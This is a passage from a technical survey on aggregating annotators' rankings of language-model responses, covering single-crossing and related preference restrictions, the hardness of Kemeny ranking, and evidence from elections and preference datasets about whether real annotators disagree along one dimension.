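Single-peaked profiles are value-restricted because, of any three responses on the line, no annotator ranks the middle one last. But the majority ranking may not match any annotator's ranking. Elkind and colleagues give an example in which three annotators rank $abcd$, $bcda$ and $cbad$, and the majority ranking is $bcad$. To find it, a developer can order the annotators by where their favourites fall on the line $a,b,c,d$. The middle favourite is $b$, so $b$ comes first. With $b$ removed, the favourites are $a$, $c$ and $c$, so $c$ comes next, and then $a$ beats $d$ by two to one. Different annotators can be in the middle at different stages, so the final ranking need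 not match any one annotator's.

*Group-separable* preferences suit annotators who think in categories. A profile is group-separable if every set of two or more responses can be split into two groups so that each annotator ranks all of one group above all of the other. For example, if $a$ and $b$ are refusals and $c$ and $d$ are answers, some annotators may rank both refusals above both answers and others the reverse, with any order within each category. Any three responses split into a single response and a pair, and no annotator ranks the single response between the other two, so these profiles are also value-restricted.

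All pairs that straddle a split then have the same votes, so one vote per split is enough to find the majority ranking. Nine responses take eight votes instead of 36. The four rankings $abcd$, $abdc$, $bacd$ and $badc$ from the earlier example of independent tastes in tone and length are group-separable, although they are not single-crossing. A second trait therefore doesn't always bring back the danger of cycles.

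In the last easy case, the annotators are arranged on a tree (a network without loops) instead of a line. A profile is *single-crossing on a tree* if, for every pair of responses, the annotators who prefer one response form a connected part of the tree, and so do those who prefer the other. For example, an annotator who ranks $abcd$ can be at the centre, linked to three others who rank $bacd$, $acbd$ and $abdc$. Each of the three reverses a different pair from the central ranking, so no pair switches along more than one link.

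With an odd number of annotators, the majority relation again matches one annotator's ranking. For each pair of responses, take the connected part of the tree whose annotators agree with the majority. Any two of these parts overlap, because any two majorities share an annotator. Connected parts of a tree that overlap pairwise all share at least one annotator, and that annotator agrees with the majority on every pair of responses.

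Removing the central annotator leaves the three outer ones, as in the earlier example where nobody holds the majority ranking. The overlap argument still works with the central place on the tree empty, so the majority ranking is still the central annotator's, which none of the other three holds. Removing annotators can therefore leave a developer without a representative annotator, but it can't create a cycle.

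To test for a tree, a developer can merge identical rankings, then link two rankings whenever no third lies between them in Kendall tau distance. The profile is single-crossing on a tree exactly when these links form no loop. *Majority relation and median representative ordering* (Demange, 2012) extends the result about representative rankings to *median graphs*. A median graph can contain loops, but for any three points there must be exactly one point that lies between every two of them.

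### Restrictions that leave the problem hard

Loosening the single-crossing condition slightly removes all of its benefits. A profile is *two-crossing* if the annotators can be ordered so that the preference between any two responses switches at most twice along the order. This could happen if annotators at both political extremes prefer an answer that attacks a centrist policy, while moderates prefer one that defends it. A developer can recognise such profiles in about $nm^2$ steps. But Constantinescu and Wattenhofer proved in *Voting in Two-Crossing Elections* that the condition places no limit on the majority margins.

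The construction starts with an annotator who ranks the responses $1, 2, \dots, m$. Each later annotator swaps one pair of neighbours until the ranking is completely reversed, and further swaps bring it back to the start. By then, every pair has switched exactly twice. For any two responses $c$ and $c'$, the list includes two rankings that both put $c$ directly above $c'$ and disagree about every other pair. Adding a copy of each next to the original raises the margin of $c$ over $c'$ by 2, leaves all other margins unchanged and creates no new switches. Repeating this produces any set of margins that are all odd or all even. Every profile of complete rankings has margins of this kind, so the Kemeny and Slater problems are as hard as they are without the restriction.

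Peters's 2026 theorem for three annotators gives a shorter proof of hardness. With three annotators in a row, a pair can switch order in only two places, so every profile with three annotators is two-crossing.

When preferences are single-peaked on a tree of responses, the best response is easy to find, but the full Kemeny ranking is not. Each annotator has a favourite and likes responses less and less as they move away from it along any branch. If the number of annotators is odd, a majority prefers one response in each neighbouring pair, and we can draw an arrow from that response to the other. Because a tree has no loops, some response has no arrow pointing to it, so it beats all its neighbours. Anyone who prefers this response to a neighbour also prefers it to everything beyond that neighbour, so it beats every other response and comes first in every Kemeny ranking.

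The remaining responses can be in any order, as we saw earlier when we added a response that everyone ranks first. Elkind and colleagues report that lines are the only trees that guarantee a majority relation without cycles, since a cycle can occur whenever a branching point has three neighbours. They list as an open question whether the full ranking is easier to compute for trees with few endpoints.

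In the third hard case, annotators and responses are points on a plane, and each annotator prefers closer responses. Such preferences are both single-peaked and single-crossing on a line, but on a plane, three annotators spread around a triangle of responses can form a Condorcet cycle. Finding a Kemeny ranking is then NP-hard even if the developer knows the position of every annotator and response. Faliszewski and colleagues point out that one reason is that the best ranking may not match the order of the responses by distance from any point on the plane.

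If the developer requires a ranking that matches some point, there are at most on the order of $m^4$ candidates, and a program can try them all. The resulting ranking may overrule more annotators than the true Kemeny ranking does, but it can be interpreted as the preferences of a possible annotator. With $d$ dimensions the number of candidates grows as $m^{2d}$, so the method soon becomes slow. Adding dimensions also weakens the restriction. Elkind and colleagues note that any set of rankings of $m$ responses fits in $m-1$ dimensions, so every set of rankings of three responses fits on a plane.

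### How far a profile is from single-crossing

The restrictions above either hold or fail. A developer can instead count the changes needed to make a profile single-crossing. *On Recognising Nearly Single-Crossing Preferences*, by Jaeckle, Peters and Elkind, compares several ways to do this, and the survey by Elkind and colleagues adds others.

| Change to the profile | Computing whether it is enough |
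|---|---|
| Remove some annotators | Polynomial, about $n^3m^2$ steps |
| Remove some responses | NP-complete |
| Split the annotators into two single-crossing groups | Polynomial, about $n^4m^2$ steps |
| Split the responses into three or more such groups | NP-complete |
| Swap neighbouring responses in annotators' rankings | NP-complete |
| Treat blocks of similar responses as one | Polynomial, about $nm^3$ steps |

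Removing annotators is easy because single-crossing preferences arrange them along a line. The method tries each annotator as the left end. It draws an arrow from one annotator to another if the second disagrees with the left end on every pair that the first does and on at least one more. Any path of arrows from the left end is a single-crossing group, and a standard algorithm finds the longest path. Identical rankings count as one point on the path, weighted by the number of annotators who share them. Single-peaked preferences arrange the responses along a line instead, and the difficulty is reversed, so removing responses is easy and removing annotators is NP-complete.

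A developer can still approximate the smallest set of responses to remove to make the rankings single-crossing. They can find one of the small forbidden patterns described earlier, delete all its responses (at most six), and repeat until none remain. This removes at most six times as many responses as necessary, which is a poor guarantee for a list of nine.

Swaps are the most natural way to describe small mistakes. Jaeckle and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time if each annotator may make only a fixed number of swaps, but the exponent in their general bound exceeds 70 when that number is two. In general, the problem is NP-hard even if the developer knows the order of the annotators.

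Making the rankings single-crossing is easy if the developer has a fixed single-crossing list of permitted rankings, for instance one computed from each response's helpfulness and harmlessness. Each annotator's ranking can then move to the nearest permitted one independently of the others. *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains* (Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this in about $m^2$ steps per ranking after some preparation. If the moves take $D$ swaps in total, then by the triangle inequality they change the total distance to any fixed ranking by at most $D$. The median of the moved rankings therefore has a total distance to the original rankings at most $2D$ above the minimum.

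The Kemeny ranking can be hard to compute even when a profile is close to single-crossing. Any two annotators form a single-crossing profile, so a group of three becomes single-crossing when one is removed. The three can also be split into two single-crossing groups, a pair and a single annotator. But the Kemeny problem is NP-hard for three annotators. Closeness helps only if it also controls the majority margins or confines the cycles to small sets of responses.

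### Blocks of similar responses

Treating each block of responses as a single response confines cycles to within the blocks. A *block* is a set of responses that every annotator ranks consecutively. Three paraphrases of the same answer might form a block, even if annotators disagree about which is best. Cornaz, Galand and Spanjaard, in *Kemeny Elections with Bounded Single-Peaked or Single-Crossing Width*, divide the responses into blocks and keep one representative of each. They choose the division that makes the largest block as small as possible while ensuring that the annotators' rankings of the representatives are single-crossing. The *single-crossing width* $w$ is the size of that largest block minus one, so a profile that is already single-crossing has width zero.

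Their 2013 algorithm has three steps:

1. Rank the representatives by majority, which is possible because their rankings are single-crossing.
2. Find a Kemeny ranking within each block separately, using dynamic programming.
3. Put the blocks in the order of their representatives.

In the paper's example, three annotators rank seven responses $abcdefg$, $acbdgfe$ and $efgdcab$. Each annotator is outvoted on some pair, so the profile isn't single-crossing. But $\{a,b,c\}$, $\{d\}$ and $\{e,f,g\}$ are blocks, and the rankings of their representatives, $ade$, $ade$ and $eda$, are single-crossing. The majority orders the blocks $\{a,b,c\}$, $\{d\}$, $\{e,f,g\}$. The best ranking is $acb$ within the first block and $efg$ within the last, so the Kemeny ranking is $acbdefg$. If the second and third annotators had ranked the last block $fge$ and $gef$, it would contain a Condorcet cycle, but resolving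 it would only require comparing the six possible orders of $e$, $f$ and $g$.

The method works because each annotator ranks one block entirely above or entirely below another. If we compare any response in one block with any response in the other, the majority therefore always favors the same block. A ranking can agree with all of these majorities without constraining the order inside either block.

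The total time is on the order of

$$m\,2^w + nm^2.$$

With 20 responses, five annotators and blocks of at most five, this takes about 2,300 steps, ignoring constant factors, compared with about 420 million for dynamic programming on the whole list.

A developer with an odd number of annotators doesn't need to compute the width. The earlier method of splitting responses into groups that beat one another by majority finds groups at least as small, and it doesn't require every annotator to keep a block together. The width is more fragile because one annotator can break up a block by ranking an unrelated response between two paraphrases. It is mainly useful for explaining when the groups will be small, which happens when the responses come in a few families and annotators disagree about the families along one dimension.

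### A few stray annotators

Suppose instead that all but a few annotators have single-crossing rankings. The median ranking of the single-crossing group is then a natural candidate for the Kemeny ranking of all annotators. The following guarantee is derived from the formula for Kemeny totals, which *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* proves as a lemma. The guarantee itself is not a published theorem.

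Let removing $k$ annotators leave an odd, single-crossing group with median ranking $\mu$. For a pair that $\mu$ orders $a$ above $b$, let $g_{ab}$ be the margin of $a$ over $b$ within the group. This is always a positive odd number. Bringing back the $k$ annotators can reduce it by at most $k$, so the margin among all annotators satisfies

$$M_{ab} \ge g_{ab} - k.$$

If every $g_{ab}$ is greater than $k$, no majority changes direction. The ranking $\mu$ then agrees with every majority and is the only Kemeny ranking of the full group. Otherwise, $\mu$ may reverse some majorities. Its total distance exceeds the minimum by at most the sum of the margins it reverses, because the best possible ranking reverses none. Each pair contributes at most $k-g_{ab}$, and nothing if that is negative, so

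$$\text{excess of } \mu \;\le\; \sum_{\{a,b\}} \max(0,\; k - g_{ab}).$$

With one stray annotator the bound is always zero, because every $g_{ab}$ is at least 1. The median ranking is therefore a Kemeny ranking of the whole group, though it may be tied with others. This doesn't contradict the hardness result for three annotators, because removing one of them leaves two, and the derivation doesn't cover even groups.

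The bound matters, for example, when two stray annotators who both rank $DACB$ join the five from earlier, who ranked $ABCD$, $BACD$, $BCAD$, $CBDA$ and $DCBA$. The strays' ranking is the reverse of the five annotators' median ranking, $BCAD$.

| Pair, as the median orders it | Margin among the five | Margin among all seven |
|---|---|---|
| $B$ over $A$ | 3 | 1 |
| $B$ over $D$ | 3 | 1 |
| $C$ over $D$ | 3 | 1 |
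| $B$ over $C$ | 1 | −1 |
| $C$ over $A$ | 1 | −1 |
| $A$ over $D$ | 1 | −1 |

Three pairs have a margin of 1 within the group, so with $k=2$ the bound is $3 \times (2-1) = 3$. The two strays reverse all three majorities and create a cycle in which $A$ beats $C$, $C$ beats $B$ and $B$ beats $A$. The median ranking $BCAD$ has a total distance of 21 from the seven annotators, while the best ranking, $CBDA$, has 19. The excess of 2 is within the bound, even though these strays rank every pair in the opposite order to the median.

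If three annotators held each of the five original rankings, the margins would be 9 and 3 instead of 3 and 1, and two strays could not change the result, whatever their rankings.

A developer who has everyone's rankings can count the majorities directly, so they usually don't need the bound. It is more useful as a safeguard against unpredictable annotators, such as people who click at random or try to manipulate the model. If at most two of 17 annotators are unpredictable, and the other 15 are single-crossing with every majority margin among them above two, the unpredictable ones cannot change the aggregate ranking.

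### Annotators who differ in several traits

Deleting strays doesn't help if most annotators differ in two or more traits at once, but a condition on the whole population can replace the requirement that annotators fit on a single line. *Intermediate Preferences and the Majority Rule* (Grandmont, 1978) studies *intermediate* preferences, where if two people agree about a pair of options, anyone whose traits lie between theirs agrees too. It shows that if the population is suitably balanced around a central point, the majority relation is the ranking of someone at that point, however many traits there are.

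The argument is short when annotators give weights to several qualities. The score from the earlier one-weight model becomes $h(x) + w_i \cdot s(x)$, where $s(x)$ now lists qualities such as harmlessness and brevity, and $w_i$ lists annotator $i$'s weights on them. Suppose the weights are symmetric around a centre $c$, so that for every annotator with weights $w$ there is another with the mirror-image weights $2c-w$. Let $G(w)$ be the amount by which someone with weights $w$ scores $a$ above $b$. Because the scores are linear,

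$$G(w) + G(2c-w) = 2\,G(c).$$

If someone at the centre prefers $a$, the right-hand side is positive, so at least one annotator in each mirrored pair also prefers $a$. At least half of the annotators therefore prefer $a$. They form a strict majority if both annotators in some mirrored pair prefer $a$, or if an annotator is exactly at the centre. The same argument applies to every pair of responses, so if every majority is strict, the centre's ranking is the Kemeny ranking.

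In this example, three responses score 0.4, 2.2 and 4 on helpfulness, 2, 0 and 1 on harmlessness, and 1, 2 and 0 on brevity. Seven equally common types of annotator weight these qualities as shown below.

| Weights on harmlessness and brevity | Scores of $a$, $b$, $c$ | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 (the centre) | 6.4, 6.2, 6 | $abc$ |
| 3, 3 | 9.4, 8.2, 7 | $abc$ |
| 1, 1 | 3.4, 4.2, 5 | $cba$ |
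| 1, 2 | 4.4, 6.2, 5 | $bca$ |
| 3, 2 | 8.4, 6.2, 7 | $acb$ |
| 2, 1 | 5.4, 4.2, 6 | $cab$ |
| 2, 3 | 7.4, 8.2, 6 | $bac$ |

All six possible rankings appear, so the profile is neither single-crossing nor value-restricted. Even so, the majority prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $a$ to $c$, each by four to three, so the majority ranking is the same as the centre's.

The symmetry condition is strong. All annotators must agree on how helpful, harmless and brief each response is, and differ only in how much they care about each quality. Their weights must also balance in every direction, which having an average does not guarantee. For example, three equal camps with the weights $(3,3)$, $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ have the same average as the seven types, but their rankings, $abc$, $bca$ and $cab$, form a Condorcet cycle.

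*Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) shows how strict this balance must be when voters can choose any point in a policy space. A policy is unbeatable under majority rule only if, for every range of directions, as many voters want to move that way as the opposite way. The condition is weaker for a short list of responses, because only the directions that separate two responses on the list matter. Rough balance is then enough, provided that preferences at the centre are clear and the margins are wide.

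Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give conditions under which no option can beat the mean voter's favourite if a challenger needs 64% of the vote to win. The favourite can still lose a simple majority vote, for example by 60% to 40%, so the result doesn't rule out majority cycles.

A finite sample can break the symmetry even if the population has it. If a developer draws three annotators at random from the seven types, their majorities form a cycle about 5% of the time. On any one pair, the sample's majority contradicts the population's 39% of the time. With 101 annotators, the figure is still about 7%, because the population's margins are narrow. Discarding annotators for low agreement or slow work can unbalance the sample further. If the population's preferences are single-crossing, a small sample may have the wrong median annotator, but it is still single-crossing,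 so its majorities never form a cycle.

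## Whether real annotators disagree along one dimension

When many people rank more than a few options, their rankings are almost never single-crossing. Majority cycles are much rarer than violations of single-crossing, at least in large public elections. Most of the evidence comes from elections, online polls and sports tables, because no published study seems to test whether people who rank a language model's responses have single-crossing preferences. In the available data, annotators contradict themselves often enough to make their rankings violate single-crossing even where their underlying preferences satisfy it.

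### Three meanings of "helpful"

The single-crossing condition can fail once annotators care about three different things. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Suppose three responses score as follows on these qualities.

| Response | Informative | Supportive | Actionable |
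|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| $b$ | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| $c$ | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The annotator who looks only for information ranks the responses $abc$. The one who looks for support ranks them $bca$, and the one who wants something to act on ranks them $cab$. These rankings form the standard Condorcet cycle, so they are not single-crossing.

The annotators don't have to be so single-minded. Suppose each gives a weight $w$ to a favourite quality and splits the rest equally between the other two. Every response's scores add up to 6, so a response that scores $x$ on the favourite quality gets a total of

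$$w x + \frac{1-w}{2}(6-x) = 3(1-w) + \frac{3w-1}{2}\,x.$$

This increases with $x$ whenever $w$ is above one third. Annotators who split their weight 40–30–30 therefore produce the same rankings as annotators who consider only their favourite quality, and the cycle remains.

But the example depends on the responses being about equally good overall. If $a$ scored half a point more on every quality, annotators with 40–30–30 weights would all rank it first, and their rankings would be $abc$, $abc$ and $acb$, which are single-crossing. Cycles are therefore most likely among responses of similar merit, such as several samples from the same well-trained model.

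Two qualities have only one relative weight, so the rankings are single-crossing by the earlier argument about helpfulness and harmlessness. A third quality adds a second relative weight. Whether the rankings remain single-crossing depends on how many of these weights differ between annotators, not on the number of qualities. If annotators judge twenty qualities but disagree only about the importance of one, their rankings are still single-crossing.

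### Labelling errors

Mistakes can also break the pattern, as in the earlier example of three annotators who each swap a different pair of neighbours in $abcd$. Suppose everyone's true ranking is $abcd$, but each annotator has a 30% chance of making one such swap, with all three pairs equally likely. The profile fails to be single-crossing exactly when all three mistaken rankings appear, and with $n$ annotators the chance of this is

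$$1 - 3(0.9)^n + 3(0.8)^n - (0.7)^n.$$

| Annotators | Chance that the profile is not single-crossing | Chance that the majority ranking is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 2.6% |
| 11 | 30% | 0.09% |
| 21 | 70% | 0.0004% |
| 51 | 99% | Practically zero |

Adding annotators makes the majority ranking more reliable, but it also makes it more likely that someone has made each kind of mistake.

### What random rankings predict

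Two theoretical results are often taken as a warning about real preferences. The first concerns cycles. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study a random process called the Luce model. As they describe it, each response has a fixed positive weight, and an annotator builds a ranking from the top down by drawing one response at a time, with a probability proportional to its weight. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely. With three or more annotators, the chance of at least one Condorcet cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. (Their paper uses $n$ for the number of responses and $m$ for the number of annotators, the reverse of the notation here.)

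A short calculation shows why. Take three annotators and equal weights, and divide the $m$ responses into separate groups of three. Of the 216 ways in which the annotators can rank one such group, 12 form a cycle, a chance of 1 in 18. The groups are independent of one another, so

$$P(\text{no cycle}) \le \left(\tfrac{17}{18}\right)^{\lfloor m/3 \rfloor}.$$

This bound is 84% for nine responses and about 0.3% for 300. Unequal weights make each group less likely to contain a cycle, but the chance can't shrink to zero if the weights stay within fixed limits.

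Liu and colleagues also calculate how likely it is that some response beats every other by a majority. In the notation used here, and for weights within fixed limits, this chance shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$m^{\,1-n/\lceil n/2\rceil}.$$

With three annotators that is $1/\sqrt{m}$, so a hundred times as many responses make such a winner about ten times less likely.

We can infer little from these results about lists of four to nine responses. The model also leaves out lasting differences in taste, the kind of disagreement that matters most here, because each Luce annotator's ranking is a fresh draw from the same process. An annotator ranks $a$ above $b$ with probability $w_a/(w_a+w_b)$, where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the two responses' weights, so a large enough crowd would rank the responses by weight, without a cycle. The cycles come from asking a few annotators about many responses of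 similar quality. In the example with three meanings of "helpful", by contrast, the cycle would persist even with three thousand annotators if they divided equally among the three meanings.

The second result is that structured profiles are extremely rare among random ones. Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, prove this for every restriction that rules out some combination of two voters' rankings, which includes single-peaked and group-separable preferences. Their theorem doesn't apply to single-crossing preferences, because any two rankings are single-crossing. But it is easy to count the single-crossing profiles directly when there are only three responses. The six possible rankings can be placed in a circle so that neighbours differ by one swap:

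$$abc,\; bac,\; bca,\; cba,\; cab,\; acb.$$

A profile is single-crossing exactly when all its rankings fit into four consecutive places. If $n$ annotators rank at random, the chance of this is

$$6\left(\tfrac23\right)^n - 6\left(\tfrac12\right)^n - 3\left(\tfrac13\right)^n + 6\left(\tfrac16\right)^n.$$

The table compares this with an exact count of single-peaked profiles from Lackner and Lackner.

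| Annotators ranking three responses at random | Single-crossing | Single-peaked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 78% |
| 5 | 59% | 38% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

When rankings are random, adding annotators makes single-crossing profiles rare but has much less effect on cycles, which become common as the number of responses grows. Lackner and Lackner quote a formula by William Gehrlein for the chance that one of three candidates beats both of the others. For an odd number of voters, that chance never falls below 15/16, or about 94%. Gehrlein assumes that every way of dividing the voters among the six possible rankings is equally likely, which is slightly different from letting each voter rank at random.

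Annotators don't rank at random. Two random rankings agree on half of all pairs on average, while InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. One-dimensional structure is much more likely when voters resemble one another. In the Mallows model, rankings cluster around a common reference ranking, and Lackner and Lackner show that single-peaked profiles become likely if the clustering is tight enough.

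### Elections, polls and sports tables

PrefLib, the largest public library of rankings, covers elections, films, types of sushi and much else. Jaeckle and colleagues reported in 2018 that none of its profiles was single-crossing or single-peaked.

Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, added 7,582 elections from other sources, mostly sports results, music charts and ratings of cities, countries and universities. To compare them fairly, they sampled 6,000 elections, each with 30 voters and 15 candidates, from 12 of their datasets. Of these, 138 (2.3%) were single-crossing and 79 were single-peaked.

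All 138 came from one dataset, the weekly rankings of fighters in the Ultimate Fighting Championship, a mixed martial arts league. Each voter in these elections is a week of the year. Time acts much like the single trait in the earlier models, because a rising fighter overtakes the others one by one. The rankings would be single-crossing in order of date if no fighter regained a lost place, but some do. The average pair of fighters changed order 0.82 times in a year, while the most changeable pair typically did so nearly three times.

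These elections also contained little disagreement. In the fighting dataset as a whole, all 30 voters agreed on 89% of pairs. In the single-crossing elections from all sources, only 6.5% of pairs (about seven out of 105) changed order between voters, although all 105 can change in a single-crossing profile. Boehmer and Schaar drew the 30 votes with replacement from an average of about 17 weekly rankings, so many votes were duplicates, which also made it easier for an election to be single-crossing.

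Most of the other elections were far from single-crossing. In about half of them, deleting 20 of the 30 voters was not enough to make the rest single-crossing. In over 40%, deleting ten of the 15 candidates was not enough. The methods for handling a few stray annotators would therefore help little with data like these.

In 86% of the same elections, though, one candidate beat each of the others by a majority. The share was about 96% in the datasets where voters mostly agreed, but only 37% when the voters were indicators of the quality of life in cities. Some of these indicators conflict, since big cities tend to have both more healthcare and more pollution.

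Even when one option beats every other, the remaining options can form a cycle. Only 383 of the 6,000 elections (6.4%) met Sen's value restriction, which guarantees that no group of the voters can produce a cycle. That is still almost three times as many as were single-crossing.

Few of these votes came from people giving their opinions. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) examined ballots that did. Some candidate beat every other head-to-head in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, but in only 74% of 22,309 online polls. Cycles may not explain the whole difference, because small polls often produce ties, and a candidate who ties with any rival hasn't beaten them all.

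| Rankings | Single-crossing | One option beats all others |
|---|---|---|
| PrefLib, as of 2018 | None | |
| 6,000 elections sampled by Boehmer and Schaar | 138 (2.3%) | 86% |
| 538 US ranked-choice elections | | 536 (99.6%) |
| 22,309 online polls | | 74% |

Political elections are not one-dimensional either. Boehmer and Schaar cite a study of two contests in the 2002 Irish general election, each with nine candidates and more than 10,000 votes. Making either one single-peaked would require deleting more than 95% of the voters. But Elkind and colleagues note that the same votes were almost single-peaked in two dimensions. Two dimensions are enough to allow a cycle in principle, yet cycles are rare in large elections, probably because opinion is uneven. A cycle requires camps of similar size that disagree in a specific way, and several conditions prevent this, including voters being roughly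 balanced around a central point.

### What annotators' labels can reveal

Few preference datasets can be used to test whether preferences are single-crossing. The test requires several people to rank the same three or more responses, and most datasets have too few annotators or too few responses per prompt.

MultiPref has four annotators per item but only two responses, so every item is automatically single-crossing. In PRISM, people from many countries talk with several models and score the answers, but they mostly write their own prompts, so few of them score the same answers. In DICES, large groups of raters judge the safety of the same chatbot conversations, but they label each conversation separately instead of ranking them.

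Community Alignment asks people to choose the best of four responses, which gives each person's favourite but not the order of the other three. In a single-crossing profile, annotators can be lined up so that any two responses switch order at most once along the line. People with the same favourite must then stand together, because someone who favours $b$ standing between two people who favour $a$ would make $a$ and $b$ switch twice. A developer can always group people this way on one prompt, so favourites can only be used to test for single-crossing when the same people answer several prompts and one line has to work for all of them.

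PluriHarms looks more promising because its annotators score how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100 and largely score the same prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues examined seven pairs of similar prompts and 100 annotators, and in 673 of the 700 possible cases the annotator had scored both prompts in the pair. Sorting each person's scores would rank the prompts by harm, with ties where scores are equal. If 100 people ranked nine prompts this way without ties, a single-crossing profile could contain at most 37 different rankings, so counting the distinct rankings would be a meaningful test. However, PluriHarms covers the harmfulness of users' requests, not the quality of a model's responses.

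Ghafouri and colleagues used these datasets to measure how consistent annotators are. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

In PluriHarms, the scores for similar prompts were at least 15 points apart in 240 of the 673 cases, or 36%. This overstates the inconsistency, because in four of the seven pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. In the three pairs with the same meaning, 17% of annotators' scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to another request for essentially the same thing.

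An inconsistent score affects a ranking only if it moves one item past another. The four pairs that differed in harm give a rough idea of how often this happens. In 31 of 392 cases (8%), an annotator scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points above the more harmful one. This is close to the 10% chance of swapping each pair in the example with four responses, where 21 annotators failed the single-crossing test 70% of the time. The true rate of reversals may be higher, since this figure leaves out those of 15 points or less. But Ghafouri and colleagues decided which prompt was more harmful, so some of the 31 cases may be sincere disagreement rather than inconsistency.

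Annotators with above-average inconsistency also scored prompts about 13 points less harmful than the others did, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average harm score was −0.65. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. An ordering of annotators from strict to lenient might therefore partly reflect how careful they were, in which case the median annotator would not represent the middle of the group's values. Careless annotators would also be hard to screen out in advance, since demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

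### Cycles from different sources

Several recent studies report "intransitive" or "cyclic" preferences, but they mean quite different things by it.

| Source of the cycle | What happens | What it implies for aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| One person | An annotator prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$ | The annotator has no ranking to aggregate |
| A majority of people | Every annotator is consistent, but the majorities form a circle | The rankings are not single-crossing |
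| Metrics | Accuracy, speed and length rank the options differently | Nothing directly about people |
| A model judge | One AI system gives contradictory verdicts | Nothing directly about people |

Cycles within one person are probably common when annotators compare responses two at a time. Suppose an annotator has a true ranking of three responses and gets each comparison wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. The answers form a cycle if only the comparison between the best and worst response is wrong, or if only that one is right, so the chance of a cycle is

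$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e).$$

If an annotator has a true ranking of three responses but gets each pairwise comparison wrong independently with probability $e$, the three comparisons form a cycle with probability $e(1-e)$. The annotator answers a repeated question differently with probability $2e(1-e)$, which is twice as large. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants contradicted their earlier answers 32% of the time. If their errors were independent, about 16% of their comparisons of three responses would form a cycle, compared with 25% for someone who answers at random. Full rankings hide these errors because they can't contain cycles, but the errors will still be there.

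A large number of human labels doesn't necessarily help to find such cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collects 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but uses them to test whether model judges are transitive. Its largest source infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. A comment counts as better than an earlier one if it has a higher score despite having had less time to collect votes. Each comment has one score and the preferred comment always has the higher one, so these preferences can't form a cycle, whatever the voters think.

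Cycles among metrics are much easier to find. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats each metric in a benchmark as a voter that ranks language models. In its results from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the ranking of three models on formal logic shows the same pattern as the three meanings of "helpful".

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
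| Time taken | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

Two of the three metrics rank GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, two rank Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and two rank GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. A subject counted if it had even one cycle among the 1,771 groups of three that the benchmark's 23 models can form. They also tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and in 1,426 of these (41%) the metrics' rankings were single-peaked in every subject, which rules out majority cycles. Benchmark designers deliberately choose metrics that measure different things, so metrics should conflict more than people who broadly agree on what makes a good answer.

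The cycles that *Voting with the Graph* found in model judges' verdicts are likewise no evidence that annotators' values conflict.

Some researchers have instead changed the reward model so that it can represent cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, predict the preference between two responses from the score

$$s(y_1,y_2) = r(y_1) - r(y_2) + v_1^{\top} W v_2.$$

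The first part is the usual difference in reward. In the second, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are lists of numbers that describe the two responses, and the matrix $W$ makes the sign reverse when the responses are swapped. This part can favour $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$. With a small Gemma model, adding it improved results by 1.23% on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The gain was especially clear on questions where several answers are equally good. This is only weak evidence that human preferences are cyclic, because a more flexible model may predict preferences better for other reasons.

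None of these studies counts majority cycles among people who rank a language model's responses. The closest evidence is from elections, where cycles at the top are rare when the electorate is large and there are few candidates.

### Which tasks are likely to fit

Single-crossing preferences are most plausible when one trade-off dominates. Suppose a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and the candidate responses range from a refusal to a general warning to a detailed explanation. Annotators may largely agree on how useful and how risky each response is, but differ in how much risk they will accept for usefulness. In that case the one-weight model applies, and the annotators can be ordered from most permissive to most cautious.

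An annotator's strictness about harm affects their ranking only when a more harmful response is better in some other way. If annotators rank responses by harm alone and agree about which is more harmful, they all give the same ranking, however strict they are. Strictness then changes only where each person draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

Annotators may also disagree along a single dimension, length, if the responses give the same facts in more or less detail and don't differ in tone.

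Open-ended tasks fit a single dimension poorly. People who judge a poem or a response to someone's grief may differ over originality, warmth, tone and form, with no reason for these tastes to go together. Political questions may fit if one issue dominates, but the Irish votes suggest that a single dimension is often too simple. On questions with a correct answer, annotators who know the subject should mostly agree, so the remaining differences are likely to be mistakes. Majority voting handles such mistakes well, but there is no reason for them to follow a single dimension.

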